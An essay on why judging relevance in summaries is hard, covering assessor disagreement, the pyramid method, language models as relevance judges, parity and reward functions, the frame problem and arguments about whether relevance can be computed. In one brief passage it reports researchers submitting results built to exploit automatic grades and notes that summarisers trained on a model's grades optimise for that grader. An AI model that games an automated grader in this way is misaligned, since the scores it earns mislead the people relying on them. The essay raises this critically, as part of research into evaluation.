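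People also disagree because they have different readers or purposes in mind. Parry and colleagues asked their judges to write down what they thought the searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is difficulty in speaking caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles), one judge imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect a sibling. The other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and needed only to know how the two conditions were connected, and so marked almost every passage as irrelevant. Their agreement with the original assessor was close to chance. Judgements also depend on what judges know, since a judge who hasn't heard of the film Dog Day Afternoon would read "Dog day afternoon meaning" as a question about a phrase.

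Stating the audience and the task should remove disagreements that arise because judges imagine different ones. A developer who writes "for a patient with no medical training who has to decide this week whether to take the drug" leaves judges much less to imagine than one who writes "summarise the trial".

But a written description may remove less disagreement than one would hope. Voorhees's assessors had a description of each request and a further explanation that averaged about 65 words, while the judges in Parry and colleagues' 2025 study had only the query. When Parry and colleagues merged their four grades into two, the overlap was about the same as Voorhees had found. The comparison is rough, because Voorhees used news articles of about 550 words and the later study used passages of about 30 words.

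Parry and colleagues also gave groups of judges a fixed explanation for three of the queries. Agreement still varied a lot from query to query, and they concluded that the wording of the query mattered more than which explanation the judges had. This is weak evidence, because there were only three queries and no clean comparison of the same judges with and without an explanation. Still, judges have to interpret the explanation too, and "a patient with no medical training" covers both people who want every detail and people who would rather not know.

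Two judges can also agree on what the reader wants but disagree on how much of it a passage must provide to count as relevant. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", both judges wanted a distance or a travel time, but only one gave some credit to a passage that just placed the airport near Paris. A sentence in the instructions could settle whether such a passage deserves credit.

A disagreement between two physicians who both know the patient is harder to settle. One may want to lead with the liver injury because she thinks patients have a right to hear about serious harms early, while the other worries that this will frighten the patient away from a drug that would probably help. They disagree about what matters, so more information about the patient would not settle it. A developer can choose one physician's view, train separate systems, or find a compromise, but each of these is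 a decision about values.

### Giving weight to several people's choices

Some evaluations allow for disagreement instead of trying to remove it. From 2003, assessors in TREC's question-answering evaluations listed the facts that a good answer might contain and labelled each one "vital" or "okay". An answer lost credit for missing a vital fact but not an okay one. Okay facts earned no credit, but including them let an answer be longer without a penalty.

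In the drug trial, an assessor might label the benefit and the liver injury "vital" and the number of hospitals "okay". The "okay" label suits the borderline facts that Mitra and colleagues' readers had trouble with, because a writer can include or omit those facts without penalty. However, a single assessor decides which facts are vital. In 2006 Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman proposed asking several assessors and weighting each fact by how many of them called it vital.

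The idea comes from the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004). Several people summarise the same source, and an annotator splits their summaries into facts. Facts with the same meaning count as one, even if one summary says "liver damage" and another says "hepatotoxicity". Each fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its facts divided by the highest total possible for that number of facts.

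Suppose four people summarise the drug trial. All four mention that the drug prevents heart attacks, three give the size of the benefit, two describe the method and one mentions the liver injury. The two most frequently mentioned facts have a total weight of 4 + 3 = 7. A summary that mentions the prevention of heart attacks and the method scores 6/7, or 0.86, and one that mentions the prevention of heart attacks and the liver injury scores 5/7, or 0.71.

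The method gives the same score to two summaries that contain different facts of equal weight, so it can rate several different summaries as equally good, as Resnick thought they might be. But like other measures of salience, it gives little weight to a serious harm that most of the writers left out.

Mixing audiences also distorts the weights. If two of the four people write for patients and mention the liver injury, while the other two write for cardiologists and describe the method, each fact gets a weight of 2. Both look moderately important, although everyone writing for one audience included the fact and no one writing for the other did. A separate pyramid for each audience avoids this but requires more summaries. A reward model that learns from pooled ratings has the same problem.

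### Language models as assessors

Human assessors are slow and expensive, so researchers have proposed using language models instead. UMBRELA, an open-source tool that Upadhyay and colleagues released in 2024, reproduces a method Microsoft developed for its search engine Bing. It prompts a model to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA in a TREC evaluation that year, using 77 sets of results from 19 teams. The ranking of systems based on UMBRELA's grades correlated highly with the ranking based on human assessors' grades, although the assessors were stricter. The researchers concluded that the tool could replace fully manual judgements for comparing systems. In the LLMJudge challenge, eight teams produced 42 sets of model-generated grades for another TREC collection. The sets differed more over individual passages than over the ranking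 of systems, as is also usual with human judges.

A model can do much the same job as a second human assessor if the test is whether systems come out in about the same order. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argue in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) that this test is too easy. A correlation across 77 entries, many of them clearly good or bad, is weak evidence that the model can tell which of the best few is better, which is the comparison that matters for future progress. They also entered results designed to exploit the automatic grades and showed that such an entry could get an artificially high score.

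A deeper objection to using language models to judge relevance is that it is circular. Ian Soboroff of NIST argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that treating a model's grades as the truth limits what an evaluation can measure. A search system that sorts passages by the same model's grades gets a perfect score, and a system with better judgement than the model loses marks wherever the two differ.

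There is also a limit to how much improvement human grades can measure, because a judge better than the assessor would lose marks wherever the two disagreed. Parry and colleagues estimated this limit by ranking results using their new judges' combined grades and scoring that ranking against the original assessor's grades. It scored 0.81 out of 1, while the best existing search systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Scores above 0.81 might therefore reflect the original assessor's opinions rather than better searching. Systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, tended to change places most when systems were ranked with different grades.

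Developers can build a language model assessor into the system it is judging, which they cannot do with human assessors. Training a summariser on a model's grades makes this problem worse, because it optimises the summariser for whatever the model grades highly. Using several models is only a partial safeguard. Zhou and colleagues found that models' priorities in summaries were similar to one another's, so their agreement could reflect a shared bias. Models could sensibly grade most of the material while people grade a random sample, including some cases where the models agree.

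### Options on a par

Even a careful judge who knows the reader well may be unable to say which of two summaries is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that sometimes there is nothing more to find out, because the options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) uses her account to argue that reward functions can't represent some human choices.

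Chang's main argument uses a small improvement. Someone tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier than the other. If they were equally tasty, adding whipped cream, which she likes, to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. But she may still find the pie with cream no tastier than the sorbet, in which case the plain pie and the sorbet weren't equally tasty.

The same thing could happen with summaries. Summary A gives more room to the liver injury, and summary B gives more to the size of the benefit. A physician thinks neither is better. Then someone fixes a clumsy phrase in A to make A⁺, which is clearly better than A, but the physician doesn't think it is better than B. No reward function r can reproduce all three judgements. If neither A nor B is better, r(A) must equal r(B). Since r(A⁺) > r(A), r(A⁺) must also be greater than r(B), which contradicts the physician's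 judgement.

The physician may find the choice hard because she doesn't know which summary is better. Chang argues that ignorance doesn't explain every hard choice, since a person can have full authority over how desserts taste to her and still find it hard to choose between two of them. This argument is less convincing for summaries, because a physician has no such authority over what will help a patient. Many of her hard comparisons may be ordinary uncertainty, which a test on real patients could reduce. Parity is more plausible where she would still be torn after seeing the test results, for instance if A left patients better informed and B left them less afraid.

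Developers have a more practical answer to the claim that parity makes a usable reward function impossible. A reward function only has to order the outputs that actually come up, and if two of them are on a par, choosing either is acceptable. For example, setting r(A) = 1, r(B) = 1.5 and r(A⁺) = 2 preserves the one firm judgement, that A⁺ is better than A, and places B arbitrarily. Rewards can always be assigned this way for a finite set of outputs, as long as the firm judgements contain no cycles.

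However, these arbitrary choices matter because training increases the reward. A system may learn to prefer B's kind of summary to A's every time because of a meaningless half-point difference. After a million summaries, its readers would know a great deal about benefits and much less about rare harms. Human writers who regarded the two kinds as on a par would probably produce some of each.

Estimating the numbers from people's choices is also a problem. Suppose physicians choose A over B half the time and A⁺ over A 90% of the time. A model that explains choices by differences in a single score will give A and B the same score, and so predict that A⁺ beats B 90% of the time. If A⁺ and B are on a par, the true figure may be close to 50%. The model will then get at least one of the three comparisons wrong, however much data it is fitted to.

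*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses representations that allow such gaps. One gives each option a range instead of a number. For example, A might get 4 to 6, A⁺ 4.5 to 6.5 and B 3 to 7, with one summary counting as better only if both ends of its range are higher. A⁺ then counts as better than A, but neither counts as better or worse than B. A system with these ranges could offer the reader both summaries or ask which she wants, but it still needs a tie-break if it has to pick one by itself.

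Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to starting from preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a bare preference for one option over another doesn't record those reasons. In their account of choice, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness. She then weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides.

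Suppose a physician compares two summaries of a drug and prefers the one that mentions liver injury. She may think that summaries should always include serious harms, she may have remembered that her patient drinks heavily, or she may just have preferred the writing. Which summary she would prefer for the next drug depends on her reason, but the recorded preference is the same in all three cases. More comparisons would help to separate the reasons only if the drugs, patients and writing styles varied enough and the developer recorded which patient she had in mind.

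Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Summarising drug trials for one kind of reader is a good candidate, since a 150-word limit forces every writer to make such trade-offs. For a general assistant, which is a much worse candidate, they propose standards appropriate to its role that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. People might agree more easily on a standard such as "mention serious harms" than on individual summaries, but somebody would still have to decide whether three liver injuries among 5,000 people are serious enough to mention.

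## Arguments that no set of rules captures relevance

A developer who adopts the standard "mention serious harms" can add a rule for deciding which harms are serious. The new rule will also contain unclear terms, and it will probably give the wrong answer for some drug or patient. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century that adding rules never fully solves this problem. In the 1960s, artificial intelligence researchers ran into a related difficulty when they tried to make a computer reason about everyday actions, such as making a telephone call.

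### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted programs to reason by formal logic, described the frame problem in 1969. One of their examples was a plan to look up someone's number and then dial it. They couldn't prove the plan would work, because nothing they had written ruled out the telephone disappearing while the caller read the phone book. They had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

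In its narrow sense, the frame problem is how to state the effects of actions in logic without also listing everything the actions leave unchanged. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude there is now a blue object in the garden. But the rules prove only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour.

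A programmer can close this gap with "frame axioms", which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program that covers 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties needs nearly 100,000 of these axioms.

It would be much simpler to assume that everything stays the same unless there is evidence that it changed. Classical logic can't express this assumption, because adding a fact to a classical system never removes a conclusion. If the program has concluded that the object is still blue, it can't withdraw that conclusion when given the fact that someone moved the object into a pot of red paint. Researchers therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new facts can cancel earlier conclusions.

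The early versions had their own problems. In an example by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. A program that assumes as few changes as possible ought to conclude that the gun becomes loaded and Fred dies, which makes two changes. But in another story, the gun becomes loaded, unloads itself for no apparent reason during the wait, and Fred survives. That also makes two changes, so counting changes doesn't favor the sensible story.

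One later solution uses a single statement for each property:

a property holds after an action if and only if (the action makes it true) or (it held before and the action doesn't make it false).

The gun now stays loaded during the wait, because waiting isn't one of the actions that unload it. In the larger example, 1,000 statements replace nearly 100,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the narrow problem as "more-or-less solved".

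However, these solutions work only after somebody has listed which actions affect which properties. They also depend on a sensible choice of properties, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor showed by inventing the property of being a "fridgeon". A particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is on. Turning off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, so it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged. A programmer who leaves out fridgeons has already judged which properties matter.

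### Dennett's robots

Philosophers use "frame problem" more broadly, for the problem of how a reasoner finds what is relevant without first examining everything it knows. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) calls the philosophers' objections to computer models of the mind "merely superficially related" to the original puzzle. That may be fair as a comment on logic, but a summariser faces the broader problem.

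The best-known introduction to the frame problem is a story about three robots in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but didn't work out that pulling the wagon out would also bring out the bomb.

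Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The designers then build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb explodes while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to the list of things it must ignore.

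R1 assumed that nothing would change except what it meant to change. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, and many programs use some version of it. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard can update the location of the cup and leave its other beliefs unchanged. This works well if the cup is empty, but if there is a spoon in it, the robot will still believe the spoon is in the cupboard.

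R2D1 fails because it has to consider an implication before it can label it irrelevant. A useful robot would have to ignore most of what it knows without considering it first. Dennett quotes a similar complaint by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, that a logical system given statements of relevance still derives all the unwanted conclusions and also derives statements about their irrelevance.

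More knowledge wouldn't have saved R1D1. Dennett imagines it knowing the exact probability of everything that might happen, including 0.5 that the door opens inwards, 0.999996 that there are no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot would still have to pick out the last of these in time to use it. Dennett therefore distinguishes the frame problem from the problem of induction, which is about what to expect given the evidence.

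A program that summarises the heart-drug trial has an easier task than the robots in one respect, because the report is forty pages long and a computer can examine every sentence in it. But the relevance of a sentence also depends on facts about the patient that aren't in the report, such as how much she drinks, and nobody can list all the facts that might matter.

### Fodor's argument that anything may be relevant

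In the late 1980s, the Canadian pharmacologist David Bailey and his colleagues tested whether alcohol changes the effect of felodipine, a drug for high blood pressure. They used grapefruit juice to hide the taste of the alcohol, and discovered that the juice itself raised the amount of the drug in people's blood. Until then, doctors who prescribed felodipine had no reason to ask whether their patients drank grapefruit juice.

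Fodor thought that all reasoning about what to believe is open to surprises of this kind. His argument that computation can't explain such reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Any fact a person knows could turn out to be relevant to any question.
2. A process that follows rules must either examine every fact or use some limit, set in advance, on which facts to examine.
3. Examining every fact takes too long.
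4. A limit set in advance will sometimes exclude a relevant fact, unless whoever sets it already knows what is relevant.
5. So no process that follows rules can find what is relevant in the way people do.

The first premise, that any fact could be relevant, is plausible, but most facts are very unlikely to be. A doctor who never asks about her patient's shoe size might one day miss something, but the expected loss is tiny. A limit that excludes shoe size is therefore a good one, even though nobody can prove that shoe size never matters.

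Another common reply is that people also overlook things. Dennett points out that people who have carefully planned how to get a piano upstairs still run into obstacles they could have foreseen. Doctors missed the effect of grapefruit juice for years. If the standard in step 5 is human performance, a program can sometimes exclude a relevant fact and still meet it.

Fodor answered that human error doesn't explain how people limit what they consider. A program that examined ten facts at random would also make mistakes, but it wouldn't diagnose patients as well as a good doctor does. The Stanford Encyclopedia agrees with Fodor on this point, and it seems right. Anyone who claims that heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) can find what is relevant still has to explain where good heuristics come from.

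A sense of relevance may come from experience. A doctor who has treated many patients learns that alcohol matters for drugs that can damage the liver. When she reads the name of such a drug, she thinks of alcohol without first listing shoe size as something to ignore, which was R2D1's mistake. Nobody had to work out in advance what would be relevant to this patient, because she formed the association while treating earlier ones. Relying on it will lead to mistakes if the new patient differs from them in a way that matters, but doctors make these mistakes too.

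Search engines show that a process can draw on a large body of information without examining all of it. A search for "banana" and "mandolin" quickly finds the pages that contain both words because the engine has already indexed billions of pages. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the hard part is working out that bananas and mandolins are relevant. Learned associations do more than an index because they supply the search terms as well as the results.

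*Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) suggests how a brain might do this. In global workspace theory, many specialised processes run at the same time, and a shared workspace makes the contributions of a few available to all the rest. When a doctor reads "felodipine", for example, a process that deals with food might respond with grapefruit, while a process that deals with shoes does nothing. Each process has to recognise only what falls within its own subject, so no central process has to sift through all the possibilities.

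This makes the search faster, but each specialist still needs a way to recognise what is relevant to it. In 1985 a specialist in food would have had no reason to respond to felodipine. The proposal therefore works best with learning, which gives the specialists their associations.

Even if these replies fail, it's not clear that rules are to blame. In *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, Samuels (2010) denies that problems of relevance are a reason to reject the view that reasoning is computation over stored representations. Dennett similarly thinks the frame problem is a problem for everyone, and he credits AI with discovering it. Anyone who believes that brains are physical systems has to explain how a brain finds the relevant fact in time.

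Fodor's argument shows that no practical set of rules can guarantee finding everything relevant, but not that a program must do worse than people. His best remaining evidence is analogy, in which someone connects two subjects that nobody had thought were related. Past experience can't have taught them that connection. It may have taught them a more general pattern that both subjects fit, but this explanation is much less complete than the one for alcohol and the liver.

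### Rules for applying rules

A writer who has found a relevant rule still has to decide whether it covers the case. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that rules alone cannot settle this. If she decided by applying a second rule, she would first have to decide whether that rule covers the case, and so on. Nobody can go through infinitely many rules before acting, but people do apply rules, so at some point they must judge without following a further rule.

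Drug regulators have faced this problem in defining "serious". E2A (1994), an international guideline on safety reporting in drug trials, classifies a side effect as serious if it is fatal or life-threatening, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes significant disability or a birth defect. These criteria settle many cases, but the guideline also allows for other important medical events, and it calls for medical and scientific judgement in identifying them. A committee could define "important", but the terms of that definition would also need judgement.

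Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives an example of how even a very simple rule needs interpretation. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the right numbers up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil thinks he has been doing the same thing all along. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil could misunderstand the explanation in the same way. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do.

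This is a convincing argument that a written rule needs an interpreter, but it doesn't show that the interpreter must be a person. A calculator that adds 2 to 1,000 gets 1,002 because of how its circuits work, without using a further rule for interpreting "add". The written principles that some developers use to train language models also rely on an interpreter, which is often another model.

Kant's account of how people acquire judgement is compatible with a mechanism that learns. He wrote that a physician may know many excellent rules and still apply them badly, because he lacks either natural judgement or enough training through examples and practice. Kant thought judgement was a talent that people could practise but not learn from instruction. Apart from the need for talent, the process he describes resembles how developers train a model on examples.

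A defender of the regress can reply that a mechanism produces an answer but doesn't make it right. If a faulty calculator added 2 to 1,000 and printed 1,004, nothing in its circuits would show that this was a mistake. It is a mistake because of how people use "add 2". This causes no trouble for arithmetic, because people agree almost perfectly about how to add 2. But two physicians may apply a standard such as "serious enough to mention in 150 words" differently, and then the developer has no agreed practice against which to check the mechanism.

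The philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus described another regress, of contexts. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. If it is making tea, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup; if it is cleaning, that it can now reach the shelf under the cup. The robot therefore has to recognise its context before it can tell what is relevant. But it recognises a context by the features that are relevant there, and according to Dreyfus it can pick these out only by using a broader context, which it must recognise in the same way.

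The regress depends on the assumption that the robot must settle the context before the relevant features. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, is sympathetic to Dreyfus but looks for a physical system that avoids the regress. He proposes one in which each part's contribution partly depends on, and partly determines, the contributions of many others. Similarly, someone solving a crossword may be unsure of two crossing answers, but each makes the other more likely, and neither has to come first. A summariser could likewise guess from the phrase "my cardiologist" that the reader is a patient, and use that guess to interpret the rest of her question. This may not always lead to the right context, but it doesn't require an infinite series of steps.

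### What skilled judges can't put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described a medical student who watches a specialist discuss a chest X-ray. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches between them, and suspects that the specialist is making things up. Over a few weeks of looking and listening, he forgets about the ribs and begins to see the lungs. He has learned what is relevant in the picture, although nobody could have given him complete instructions for seeing it.

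Dreyfus found the same pattern in other skills. Beginners follow rules they can apply without understanding the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed. Experts respond to the situation as a whole, and when asked for their rules, they may fall back on the ones they learned as beginners. A developer who builds a program from expert interviews could therefore end up with one that never performs better than a beginner.

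The philosopher John McDowell gave the argument its strongest form in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He was writing about moral judgement, but he described it partly as the ability to see which fact in a situation matters most, so his argument applies to summaries as well. With Polanyi's point as its first premise, it goes:

1. Skilled judges often can't state what they go by.
2. If they write down a rule anyway, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically gives what they themselves consider the wrong answer.
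3. However carefully they revise the rule, this will keep happening.
4. So no rule that anyone could write down captures their judgement.

The first premise does little to support the conclusion by itself, because a formula can describe a skill even if the skilled person has never heard of it. Fluent English speakers can't state most of the language's grammar, but linguists can work out many of the rules. Polanyi himself gave a formula for keeping a bicycle upright, which relates the sharpness of each turn to the rider's speed and angle of lean. Cyclists don't know this formula, and knowing it wouldn't help them much.

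The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3, which are both predictions about cases that haven't come up yet. The history of AI gives them mixed support. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules that its makers had drawn from medical experts. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists judge its choices for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing which choices were the program's. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five medical faculty members who took the same test.

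Ten patients is a small test, but the result makes it hard to believe that written rules can never capture expert judgement. Still, as Dreyfus would have pointed out, MYCIN had the advantage of working in a narrow field, and its makers had decided beforehand what it could ask about. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a general limit of AI's early successes, which came in areas where the possibly relevant facts were fixed and known in advance. A program that summarises trials for any patient who asks has no fixed list of relevant facts to work from.

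A more general objection is that people can show through examples what is relevant even when they can't state the rules they use. The student in Polanyi's example learned from X-rays and a specialist's remarks about them, and a developer can collect thousands of examples of both. Lin and colleagues' omission detector and Wu and colleagues' question-rating model were trained on people's judgements, and both did better than prompted language models.

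McDowell could say that a trained model is just a very long rule, and that people will keep finding cases it gets wrong. This is probably true. But good physicians will also keep finding cases that other good physicians get wrong, so such cases don't show that the model lacks judgement. The argument from uncodifiability doesn't establish how often the model errs, how badly, or whether anyone would notice, which is what matters in practice.

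Dreyfus may have been closer to accepting this than his reputation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he admired the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past experience shapes a set of stable patterns of activity that sort situations by the response they call for. Dreyfus liked that the model didn't store what mattered as a list of statements. His main target was therefore explicit representation, which a network that learns from examples doesn't obviously use.

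But examples have a weakness too, because the same set can fit several rules. Every number up to 1,000 fitted both "add 2" and the odd version of the rule that Wittgenstein's pupil followed. Similarly, if every serious harm in a training set of summaries was also common, the data can't distinguish "mention serious harms" from "mention common harms". Only new cases, such as the rare liver injury, would show which rule the model had learned.

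### Putting the frame problem to language models

Language models are unlike the programs that Fodor and Dreyfus attacked. Most are transformers, which compare each token of a text with the tokens before it and calculate how much each should influence what comes next. Nobody writes rules for these comparisons, because the model learns how to make them in training. The model examines everything in its prompt, but it makes many of the comparisons at once, so Fodor's premise that this takes too long doesn't hold for a forty-page report. The knowledge it gained in training is spread across its internal numbers, and it doesn't search that knowledge one fact at a time.

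Researchers can test whether the right facts then influence the answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) uses a prompt that casts the model as a guide in a city and lists ten things happening there. They include a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, late trains, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in bloom in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the choice of route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. A further question adds that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

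Oka gave this prompt zero-shot (without worked examples) five times to each of 13 models. GPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria worth ten points each, including the selection of relevant information, adaptability and the quality of the route. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 53.6 out of 60. GPT-4o itself scored 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. On selecting relevant information alone, these four averaged between 7.4 and 9.2 out of ten. The nine open models scored between 0 and 28 overall.

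Oka concludes that some of the closed models may be acquiring the capacities needed to give meaningful and stable answers to these old problems. The open models' low scores are weak evidence against this, because all of them were tiny by the standards of the time. The largest had fewer than four billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Developers have since replaced the closed models.

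The test's best feature is that the relevance of a fact changes with the visitor's goal. The late trains hardly matter to a visitor walking to the library, but they matter once she wants to go on to the museum. A fixed list of relevant facts would be wrong in one of these cases. The high-scoring models generally handled the change, even though no programmer had written them a rule for it.

The scores are harder to trust. GPT-4o, which was also one of the models being tested, did all the marking, and Oka didn't compare its marks with any person's. It was given all five of a model's answers together, so it could mark them for consistency with one another. The prompt doesn't include a map, so nobody can tell whether the collapsing building is near the library or which route is best. There were also no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Oka acknowledges several of these limits,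 including the reliance on a single model as marker and that a written scenario doesn't reproduce a real task.

Even with perfect marking, the test would leave out most of what made the problem hard for Dennett's robots. Somebody had already reduced a city to ten facts and instructed the model in the prompt to sort them into relevant and irrelevant ones. R2D1 could have done that, since it would have had only ten facts to label before the bomb went off. The new information about the closed path was in the same prompt, so the model didn't have to notice a change while doing something else.

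High scores on such a prompt are still evidence against the claim that every process must check a complete list of relevant facts or fail, because they show that training can produce sensible judgements of relevance in situations nobody wrote rules for. However, they can't show that a model will take the bomb into account when nobody has asked about it.

Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, believe that a machine that learns meaning from language still faces a contemporary version of the frame problem. They blame the original version partly on confusing the symbols in a programming language with the symbols people use. They think a machine would have to learn the meaning of human symbols for itself, by experiencing situations in which a word is relevant, and that the machine's own goals determine what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia names Samuels among the philosophers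 whose work supports the view that the frame problem can also arise for neural networks.

The emphasis on goals is useful, but the goals that matter in a summary are the reader's. A language model can learn from medical writing that patients care about liver damage without having a body or wanting to keep one healthy. It is much less likely to learn from such writing what a particular patient cares about, unless she says so.

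A closer equivalent of Dennett's story would be a long conversation in which nobody points to the relevant fact. Early on, the patient mentions that she drinks grapefruit juice every morning. An hour later she asks for a summary of a trial whose report names the enzyme that breaks down the drug but doesn't mention fruit. A good doctor might make the connection, and a model might too, because medical writers have described this interaction many times. It would be harder to test whether a model could have made the connection in 1985, when graders would have marked it irrelevant.

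## Arguments that relevance cannot be computed or learned

The usual objections to writing rules for relevance leave open the possibility that a model could learn to judge it from examples. Two recent arguments would rule that out. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that finding what is relevant isn't a computation, so no program, trained or not, could fully do it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a computation, but offer a mathematical proof that learning to reproduce it from data would take an unrealistic amount of time.

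### No theory of relevance

Relevance realization is the process by which a living thing picks out what matters to it from everything around it. Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argued that explaining this process is a problem throughout cognitive science. On their view, there can be a theory of how people find what is relevant, but not of relevance itself.

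A listener's notes on one of Vervaeke's lectures, *Ep. 30*, outline the reasoning. Scientists generalise from some members of a category to the rest, which works only if the members are alike. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of gold can expect the next sample to melt at the same temperature. Relevant facts aren't alike in this way. A liver injury is relevant to a heart patient and a closed path is relevant to someone walking to a library, but we learn nothing about the second by studying the first.

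Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance to fitness in biology. No trait makes an animal fit in every environment, since thick fur that keeps it alive in the Arctic would kill it in a desert. But biologists still have a good theory of how natural selection produces fit animals. Vervaeke and colleagues similarly describe a mind that makes strategies compete, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones, and keeps shifting its effort to whichever is working.

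This is a good argument against any fixed list of relevant kinds of fact. But a calculation can pick things out even if they have no feature in common. A strong chess move may be a capture, a retreat or a quiet pawn move, and chess programs find such moves by working out where each one leads. Calculating the value of information can identify relevant facts in a similar way, by comparing the choice a reader would make with and without each fact. Jaeger and colleagues, who include Vervaeke, evidently accept that the lack of a common feature does not by itself rule out computation, because they describe the earlier account of competing strategies as still computational.

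### Small worlds and large ones

Their further argument depends on a distinction between small worlds and large ones. Chess is a small world, because the board, the pieces and the rules are fixed and every problem is well defined. Living things are in a large world, where few problems come well defined and new situations keep turning up. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In a large world, nobody can list in advance all the features of a situation that might turn out to be relevant.
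2. These features have no common property from which anyone could derive the list.
3. Looking for the relevant features is itself a problem that needs limits on where to look. Setting those limits is another such problem, and so on without end.
4. So nobody can completely formalise the process of finding what is relevant.
5. An algorithm works only inside a formal frame that someone has given it.
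6. So finding what is relevant isn't an algorithmic process.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that rules of thumb don't help to determine what is relevant. A doctor may have the rule "ask about alcohol if the drug can damage the liver", but to recognise that the rule applies, she must already have spotted the relevant features of the case. They extend the argument to machine learning, saying that even when a program finds its own patterns in data, a programmer has supplied the frame, if only indirectly.

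They accept that a program can mimic the process of judging relevance and approximate parts of it, but think it will always miss some "semantic residue". They compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there are true statements it cannot prove.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that living things can tell what is relevant, and algorithms can't, because living things have goals of their own. A cell dies if it stops producing the enzymes and membranes that keep it going, so some things are good or bad for it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison is sorting its surroundings by what matters to it, without knowing it. It inherited the habit from many generations of trial and error. Nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, so they say it never encounters the problem of relevance. They also draw on the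 theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that algorithmic models can't completely capture systems whose parts produce one another in a circle, as a cell's do.

### From "not formalised" to "not computable"

The weakest part of the argument is the move from step 4 to step 6. A program needs a specification of its possible inputs, not a list of everything that might matter. A language model's inputs are sequences of tokens, and its designers chose the tokens without knowing what people would write with them. A patient could have typed "I drink grapefruit juice every morning" in 1985, when no doctor would have listed it as relevant to felodipine. Training can also make a model respond to patterns that no designer chose.

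Jaeger and colleagues would say that the tokens and the training objective are the frame. That is fair, and such a frame does exclude some information. A system that only reads text can't detect that a patient's skin is turning yellow unless someone mentions it. But a doctor on the telephone can't either, and nobody would treat that as evidence about whether her judgement can be computed.

The regress in step 3 is a problem for living things too. If limiting a search always required another search, the bacterium would never reach the sugar. It does so because evolution has already set the limits. A trained model also starts with limits set by a long process of trial and error. Evolution and training differ in many ways, but the regress does not depend on those differences, so if one can stop it, the other should be able to as well.

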